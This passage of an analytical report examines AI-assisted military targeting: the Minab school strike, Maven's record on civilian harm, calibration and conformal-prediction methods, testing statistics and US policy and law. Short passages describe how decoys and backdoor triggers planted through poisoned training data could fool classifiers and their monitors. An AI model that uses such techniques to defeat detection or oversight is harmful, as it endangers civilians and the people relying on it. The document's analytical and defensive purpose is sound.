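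Scores can also affect how confident people are in their own judgment. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study published in November, asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then practised with a neural network that was right 94% of the time, seeing its output after each of their own judgments. Finally, they judged new images without help.

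All three groups in the experiment saw the same network, but its output took a different form in each:

- One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a network that was right so often.
- Another group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the network's accuracy and were therefore often close to 0 or 1.
- The last group saw only the labels.

Only the group that saw the original, worse-calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its expected calibration error fell by 0.046. According to the study's fitted curve, a typical novice in this group who felt 95% sure was right about 70% of the time before seeing the network's output and about 83% of the time afterwards. Accuracy at recognising cancerous cells started at about 70% and rose by only three or four percentage points in all three groups. The improvement in calibration came mostly from participants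 giving fewer extreme answers.

This is probably because the novices were already overconfident, and the network reported high confidence so consistently that it gave them no example of doubt. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which working with an AI moved people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average confidence. This worsened calibration for the majority, who had started out overconfident.

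A targeting system should still display well-calibrated scores, because an analyst decides with the score on the screen, whereas the study tested people after the network had been removed. The result may be a reason to train analysts on different scores from those they will see in operations. The participants also knew that half of the cells were cancerous, so the study did not test whether people can allow for a low base rate.

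### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 deaths, down from earlier Iranian figures of 168 and at least 175. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The count of 182 comes from CNN, which quoted Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed, but this may be a misunderstanding, since other outlets gave 168 as the total.

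Public evidence clearly shows that the building had become a school years before it was bombed. It was once part of a base belonging to the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Later, three public entrances were added, a sports field was marked on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The nearby watchtowers were also gone. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

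Strong evidence also indicates that an American missile hit the school. Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base that day, and the United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks. According to Airwars, as of June the US military had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

### The outdated record

Accounts of why the school became a target come almost entirely from unnamed officials. People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary findings told The New York Times that data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. The missile therefore probably hit the building it was aimed at, and the later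 steps of the pipeline appear to have worked even though the target was wrong.

An analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

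The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the flaws and instead described its analysts' work as thorough.

Entries that were correct when written can become wrong. If 1% of the sites on a list turn into schools, homes or shops each year, almost 10% of the ten-year-old entries will be wrong. Many routine checks would miss these errors. Staff might confirm that a building of the listed size stands at the listed coordinates, but converting a naval building into a school changes neither its size nor its position, so a match is about equally likely whether or not the building has been converted. The sports field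 and the painted walls were much better evidence, but only someone with a recent image could see them.

This kind of mistake predates AI targeting. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

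### The bypassed warnings and the approval

Senior commanders approved strikes, including the one on the school, despite warnings in important databases that their data was old, according to CNN's sources (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

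The public accounts do not describe the alerts in detail. If the alerts depended only on the age of the data, they could not have shown which sites had changed, and an alert that appears on hundreds of targets is easy to dismiss. Analysts might still have been able to check the flagged targets. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and comparing each with a new image took an hour, 50 analysts could finish in 12 hours. A building also stays where it is, so delaying an attack on it by a day usually matters less than delaying an attack on a mobile launcher. Commanders may have wanted to hit the base before its personnel could leave, but the anonymous sources did not give that as the reason.

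Planners also reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, although it is unclear whether the school was among them. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But former officials told Semafor that reviewers with no older image to compare with the current one would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

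US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Ignoring an alert is also hard to reconcile with the attacker's legal duty to verify targets, which Human Rights Watch (2026) cited in the Minab case.

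A person very probably approved the strike. CNN's sources say senior commanders approved it, and David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). No public document names the person or shows what that person saw on the screen.

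### What the unpublished inquiry leaves open

The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. Central Command has held them since. A US official told Cohen that the findings were delayed because the events needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings, according to O'Connor.

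After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence in a third stage of the damage assessment. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered that stage for the Minab strike by early July. One US official told CNN the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, but another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time. In the meantime, only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with those involved in the strike, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

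In March, investigators did not know how the outdated data reached Central Command or whether the DIA held newer information. The public also does not know who dismissed the alerts, whether those people knew the Minab entry was among those affected, or whether anyone looked at a recent image of the building. President Trump has said he does not think there can be a conclusive report.

### AI's part in the strike

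In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software caused the error. The officials thought this was unlikely and believed the error was a common human mistake. Albergotti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a "deliberate" target, meaning that staff had selected it in advance, and had probably been on a list for years. US forces mostly use AI to identify unknown or moving targets, so they would not have needed it to find this one.

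Bloomberg's September report, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the failures these officials described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Some coverage went further than the findings. Erfan's (2026) newsletter article is headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but its text lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts alongside AI.

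Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. Software that ranks targets from a stored list can work as designed and still recommend a school if the list describes the school as a naval building. Staff might then take the recommendation as a sign that somebody had checked the site. That would be over-reliance on AI, even though the error began with people who left an entry unchanged. Palantir's statement could also be true if "at fault" means that the software malfunctioned.

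Reports also differ on what Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither says what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab site.

The known fault was an outdated record. There is no public evidence that anyone spoofed a sensor, and nobody has shown that a classifier mislabelled the school. The strike is good evidence that an old error can go uncorrected through a fast pipeline and lead to an attack, but it is not evidence about the accuracy or calibration of Maven's computer vision. To find out how much the software contributed, investigators would need Maven's log for the site. It should record whether the software recommended the building,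 which data it used, and whether the alert about old intelligence appeared beside the recommendation.

### The case for AI checks on human errors

Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike. Software can compare old and new satellite images of every site on a list, which few human teams have time to do, and an internet search would have found the school. A scan of Iranian business listings also found it. According to Semafor's sources, US forces already have computer vision that can look for changes between images, but reviewers normally request it only after they notice something odd. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

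Such a program could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian, and that the program flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It would flag 18 of the 20 changed sites and 98 sites that are still military. At 20 minutes per site, analysts would need about 39 hours to check the flagged sites, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. They would still miss the two changed sites that the program did not flag, and may trust unflagged sites too much.

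This kind of check is one of the more promising uses of AI in targeting for two reasons. It does not need a very accurate classifier, because a false alarm takes 20 minutes of an analyst's time and does not kill anyone. It also uses evidence from outside the target database, so it would still work if an entry there were wrong.

Better detection alone might not have saved the school. An analyst had already spotted the change, but the analyst's note did not reach the people who needed it. Software had also produced alerts about old data, which commanders reportedly bypassed. A new program that found the sports field would have helped only if its finding had reached the target database and someone had been required to resolve it before approving the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails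 to verify its intelligence. He also warned in the Semafor article that people could come to rely on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that type of error. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Lewis also argued that the biggest risk is failing to check results afterwards, because without such checks a military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

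### Civilian harm after Maven's introduction

The US military has published little that would allow outsiders to make that comparison. *Maven's dawn* (2026), which Shabibi wrote for Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, examines Maven's early use and describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the project.

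A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error came at a different level of identification, when the vehicle was treated as hostile. Without Maven, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. Software that finds more objects can therefore increase civilian harm if people do not improve as much at working out who is in them. However, an observer might have spotted the vehicle a minute later, with the same outcome.

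Officials have rarely linked Maven to particular strikes. According to Airwars, they first did so publicly in 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

For Somalia, Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces.

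| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but this is not strong evidence of a real change. If the true share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

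The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed rules requiring near certainty before a strike. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, not only those who posed a threat to the United States. They also needed less coordination with intelligence agencies beforehand. Only about nine months of the earlier period fell under the new rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

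Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Maven could have too, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. It could also have prevented some deaths while other changes made the campaign more dangerous for civilians. Researchers would have to separate these effects by comparing similar strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in a large enough sample, and concludes only that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

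Palantir defended Maven in general terms, telling Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". According to Bot Mutiny, the article did not include a response from the Pentagon, the only party that could supply the missing data.

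## How calibration can be tested and repaired, and where that fails

Engineers can often correct a classifier's confidence scores without retraining it. They run it on labelled images it was not trained on, compare its scores with how often it was right, and calculate an adjustment. The adjustment works on new images only if the classifier makes the same kind of mistakes on them.

### Rescaling the scores

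The simplest adjustment is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw number by the same constant, T, before softmax turns it into a score:

**score_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)**

Engineers find T by keeping the network's weights fixed, trying different values on the held-out images and choosing the one with the lowest average loss. A T above 1 brings the scores closer together. In the earlier example, a T of 2 lowers the "missile launcher" score from 0.83 to 0.61 and raises the "fuel truck" score from 0.12 to 0.24, given raw numbers of 2.8 for "missile launcher", 0.9 for "fuel truck" and 0 for "bus".

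Temperature scaling never changes a label, because the highest raw score stays the highest. With only two categories, it also keeps all the vehicles in the same order, so a crane lorry that scored higher than a launcher still does. A unit could have got the same list of targets by moving its cut-off instead.

In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (September 2026), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested such repairs on software for search-and-rescue robots (the "SAR" in the title, not radar). One model classifies patches of ground by terrain, and the other labels individual pixels. The team calculated T from simulated images of a disaster site, then applied it to other simulated images and to photographs of a physical copy of the site.

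| Model and test images | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrain model, simulated | 60% | 0.385 | 0.055 |
| Terrain model, real | 58% | 0.403 | 0.067 |
| Pixel model, simulated | 54% | 0.448 | 0.201 |
| Pixel model, real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 0.642 |

The terrain model was overconfident by about the same amount on simulated images and photographs, so a T of 12 worked for both. The pixel model was overconfident only in the simulation. On the photographs, nearly all its labels were right and had scores close to 1. Dividing its raw numbers by 19, the value that suited the simulation, lowered its average score on the photographs to about 0.34. Two methods that are more flexible and adjust each category separately also worsened its calibration on the photographs, giving an ECE of about 0.25.

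Nobody could have known from the simulated images which model the repair would damage. To find out, engineers need labelled images from the place where they will use the software. Similarly, if the held-out images contain no decoys, engineers will choose T as if decoys did not exist. A T high enough to allow for decoys would also lower the scores of real launchers.

Gharoun and colleagues object that ordinary rescaling treats every label alike, whether or not it is likely to be right. Their method first estimates which labels are probably wrong, then moves only those labels' scores towards an even split between categories. On two standard sets of photographs, it left fewer wrong labels with high confidence. The estimate depends on how closely an image resembles known examples, so the method would probably classify the label on a good dummy launcher as likely to be right.

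### Estimating a new base rate

The earlier formula for correcting scores to a new base rate needs an estimate of that rate. Engineers can get one from the classifier's own output. If r is the share of vehicles that it labels as launchers, d its detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then r = b × d + (1 − b) × f, and the base rate is

**b = (r − f) / (d − f)**

In the running example, the pipeline has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it labels 194 of 10,000 vehicles as launchers. The formula gives the true share of launchers as (0.0194 − 0.01) / 0.94, or 1%, which is correct.

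This works only if launchers and other vehicles still look as they did when engineers measured d and f. Suppose a new camera raises the false-alarm rate to 3% without anyone noticing. The pipeline now labels 392 vehicles as launchers, and the formula puts the base rate at 3.1%. Using this estimate, software would convert a score of 0.95 from balanced training data to a 38% chance of a launcher, instead of the 16% it would get with the true base rate. The correction would raise every score just as the labels became less reliable. Decoys raise scores in the same way, because the formula counts them as launchers.

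### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and a stated chance that the set contains the right one. For a chance of 90%, the basic method has four steps:

1. Take 99 labelled images that the network did not learn from.
2. For each image, subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A high result means that the network found the correct answer unlikely.
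3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.80, which means every label that scores 0.20 or more.

An image with scores of 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05 gets the set "missile launcher". One with scores of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets "missile launcher or fuel truck".

The method does not require calibrated scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its result is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. But this argument fails if the new image comes from a different camera or climate, or if an enemy chose what the camera would see.

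Even a guarantee that holds may be of little help with rare targets. If every set contained only "other vehicle", the sets would be right for 99% of the 10,000 vehicles but would miss every launcher. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate limit for each category. But even with 95% coverage in both, 5% of the 9,900 other vehicles, or 495, could get a set containing only "launcher", which is about five times the number of real launchers.

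When Argüello Ron and colleagues applied a standard version of the method to the terrain model, every set contained all five possible labels. Such sets always include the correct label, but they are useless because they rule nothing out. The model put almost all its confidence on one label even when that label was wrong, so the method could reach the required coverage only by including every label.

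An adaptive version did better by making its sets larger or smaller depending on how often recent sets had contained the right label. With goals of 95%, 90% and 80%, its sets contained the right label 95.7%, 90.7% and 80.6% of the time. They were still large, averaging 4.2, 3.5 and 2.5 of the five labels. The adaptive version also needs to receive the right label soon after each prediction. In a war that label may never arrive, and if analysts record a destroyed decoy as a launcher, the software will adjust to the wrong label.

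### Recognising unfamiliar images

Software can also try to detect images unlike its training data and pass them to a person. A typical method compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images, and sets the image aside if the difference is too large. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that models could not do this robustly.

A change across a whole batch of images can be easy to detect. Argüello Ron and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell simulated images from real ones, using only the average and spread of red, green and blue in each image. Given one simulated and one real image, it would correctly tell which was which 99.9% of the time. However, it had learned from examples of both kinds, and a military rarely has examples of conditions it has not yet met. Detecting the change also did not repair the predictions. When the team used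 the classifier to give more weight to the simulated images that most resembled real ones, the prediction sets still contained every label.

A good decoy defeats this kind of detector because it looks familiar. An object carrying the trigger for a backdoor may defeat it too. A backdoor is a hidden response that poisoned training data can create. The National Academies consider testing for every possible trigger intractable. For attacks meant to lower overall performance, they suggest software that monitors for a decline during use, and they want testers to plant a simulated backdoor to check that the software detects it. But a trigger that an enemy used on only a few vehicles would barely change overall performance.

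### Declining to label

A classifier can leave doubtful cases to people. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, tested this on viruses used in gene therapy, which their network sorted into three types. The software passed 34.5% of the cases to a person, including 72.5% of those the network had misclassified. The error rate among the remaining cases was 6.9%, compared with 16.8% when the network labelled everything. Recalibrating the scores without passing on any cases lowered the error rate only to 16.5%.

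The method uses fairly elaborate geometry to calculate how reliable each label is. But for a given label the result depends only on its recalibrated score, so a simple cut-off on that score would send the same cases to people. The improvement came from giving people the hardest third of the cases, and it assumes that they get those cases right.

It also assumes that wrong labels tend to have low scores. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, simulated cloud, noise and blur caused at least one satellite image in ten to get a wrong label with a score above 0.9, and a cut-off of 0.9 would let all of those through. An enemy could also overload the analysts who review uncertain cases by creating many doubtful objects. If the software passed on 34.5% of 1,000 targets a day and each took 20 minutes to check, the checks would take 115 hours of analysts' time each day.

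Skipping hard cases without reporting them is worse, because it can make software look better than it is. The pixel model labelled 6% of pixels in the simulated images but only 1% in the photographs. Testers measured accuracy and calibration only on the pixels it labelled, so its accuracy seemed to rise from 54% on the simulated images to 98.5% on the photographs, while its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the share of the scene that a model labels. An operator should also be able to see which vehicles the software examined and rejected, and which it could not judge.

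### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare error

Testers who find no errors cannot conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, called the 95% upper bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small,

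**upper bound ≈ 3 / n**

| Trials with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | False targets at that rate among 9,900 other vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 297 |
| 300 | 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 if one mistake occurs. Every trial must involve an object that is not a target. Showing that the rate of missed targets is also below 0.1% would take 3,000 trials with real launchers, which few militaries could arrange for an enemy's equipment.

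The trials must also be independent. Argüello Ron and colleagues had 11,413 patches of ground from the real site, but these came from only 72 photographs. When the team accounted for the similarity of patches within a photograph, the uncertainty in its results roughly tripled. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so about a ninth as many independent patches would have given the same precision. The rise in the terrain model's ECE from 0.385 to 0.403 could then have been due to chance.

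Wartime data seldom meet these conditions. Analysts mostly investigate objects that the software labelled as targets, so they learn little about the targets it missed. A strike may destroy the evidence of what an object was. The weather, the terrain and the enemy's methods change, so results can quickly become out of date. Retraining changes the classifier, so earlier trials may no longer apply to it. Maven's suppliers retrained some of its software overnight in 2022, which would have left little time for 3,000 new trials.

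### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on testing such software in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". AI in these weapons must be resilient to spoofing, and its definition of "failure" covers decoys, jamming and human error. Developers must retest a weapon after changes, and someone must monitor whether new surroundings call for more tests.

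Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive ones are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't mention probability calibration. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it says does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Officials could decide that a weapon meets that standard after 300 trials or after 30,000.

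The directive appears to leave out decision-support software because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". This boundary is odd in practice, because the testing rules cover software that finds, identifies and ranks targets for an operator when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but apparently not when the same software sends its labels to a map in a headquarters.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating software that can select and engage targets as a weapon in its own right. But its definition covers only software that can do so without further human intervention, so it might exclude a platform that waits for a person's approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive explicitly to decision-support systems. They want a named person to be accountable for each attack that involves AI targeting, and lawyers to review the software as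 a means or method of warfare.

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about September 3, to update the directive. It also requires annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it, so the requirements above are those of the 2023 text.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support software. He also asked how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk that an enemy might manipulate a system into attacking friendly forces or civilians (Gallego, 2026). The United States could lose access to bases in an allied country after such an incident, which would give an enemy a motive to cause one.

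Congress has also been working on rules, as Arms Control Today reported in 2026 in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already calls for a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. Because this applies to models and not only to weapons, it could cover decision-support software even if the directive does not.

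### Proposals for stating uncertainty and for binding tests

In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Reed, an Air Force major, proposed a military standard that would require every piece of digital information to carry a measure of its uncertainty. Each system would pass this measure on, so that the final user would see the combined uncertainty of the sensor, the video link and the original intelligence. Commanders could then set minimum levels of certainty for different actions. For example, software that identifies objects in space could update the official catalogue by itself if it was more than 95% certain. Between 75% and 95%, it would look for matching signals intelligence or ask a person.

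Such a standard would prevent a 55% label and a 99% label from looking identical at the next stage, but it would not make the numbers correct. A classifier that was 95% confident and right 60% of the time would still update the catalogue by itself. Each report would also still need a record of its origin to prevent double counting.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, calls for tests that a system must pass before the military can use it. The tests would cover spoofing, degraded sensors, lost communications, and vehicles that allies have captured or bought from the other side. Specialist teams would look for weaknesses and could block a system. Ruzic writes that programme managers can currently acknowledge such findings and still go ahead by declaring the risk acceptable.

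Ruzic also wants contractors to document where their training data came from, and commanders to have clear authority to switch off software that behaves erratically. Another suggestion is to display scores in a form such as "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". This would warn operators, but the range would run up to 107%, and a figure measured on familiar data would understate the error in unfamiliar conditions. It would be more useful to tell operators how often similar labels had been right, in how many trials and under what conditions.

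None of these repairs to scores would have corrected the outdated database entry reported at Minab. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders cannot check whether any changes US Central Command has made since the strike address the failures investigators found. Staff could, however, use the arithmetic of rare errors to check target lists. If they compared 300 randomly chosen entries with recent images and found no civilian sites, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the entries on the list were wrong, though a list of 1,000 targets could still contain almost ten wrong entries.

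### Verification and doubt in the law of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to verify their targets. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one. If they doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's manual on the law of war has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

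Overconfident software can weaken this protection, which depends on doubt. An analyst who sees a score of 0.99, or a database entry marked "military", may feel no doubt. The duty to verify is especially important with such software because it applies even when nobody is in doubt.

The protocol sets no numerical threshold for "doubt". Taken literally, a ban on attacking when there is any doubt would rule out almost every attack, since no identification is completely certain. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that the person was a combatant.

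Some people favour a numerical threshold because software needs a cut-off anyway, and if commanders don't choose one openly, an engineer may choose it without thinking about the law. A number also makes the consequences clear. For example, "more likely than not" would allow an attack at 51%, and about 49 of every 100 such attacks would hit something that was not a target. Opponents reply that what is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger of waiting and the harm expected, and that no single number can account for all of these. They also worry that a commander would treat any score above the threshold as permission to attack.

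A confidence threshold seems more defensible as a minimum requirement for an attack than as sufficient grounds for one. A military could forbid attacks below 95% and still require a further check at 99% whenever one was feasible. The minimum would also have to apply to the probability that the target is lawful to attack, corrected for the base rate, rather than to a classifier's raw score for "truck".

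### The cost of waiting

Checks take time, and a launcher that the military leaves alone may kill people. Whether to wait for a check depends on how likely the target is to be real and how much can go wrong in the meantime. Let p again be the probability that the target is real, F and M the costs of a false and a missed target, and e the chance that a real target escapes or attacks during the check. If the check always gives the right answer, waiting is better when

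**(1 − p) × F > p × e × M**

Suppose F is nine times M, and a launcher has a 10% chance of escaping during the check. If the identification is 80% likely to be correct, the expected loss is 1.8M from attacking at once and 0.08M from waiting. At 99%, the losses are nearly equal, at 0.09M and 0.099M. The objection to waiting is therefore strongest when the identification is almost certain, or when the target could do great harm within seconds, as an incoming missile could. For a building, the chance of escape, e, is usually close to zero.

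Overconfidence distorts this choice too. If software displays 99% confidence that vehicles are launchers when only 90% of them are, the expected loss from attacking at once is 0.9, ten times what the commander calculates.

Another objection is that testing delays the delivery of new software to the military. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia already uses fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from each attack. A Small Wars Journal article replies that weeks of testing take less time than the months-long pause that would follow if untested software killed allied troops. This is plausible, but the article's main precedent is the loss of the Tornado in 2003, which led to temporary reviews of Patriot deployments. The article also doesn't estimate how many targets a military would miss during testing.

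The two positions are closer than they seem, because CSIS wants the United States to gain its experience in training and exercises. Organisers of an exercise know what every vehicle is, so they can count false and missed targets directly and repeat the trials in fog, with decoys or with a misaligned camera. But they can test only the deceptions they think of, and an enemy will look for others.
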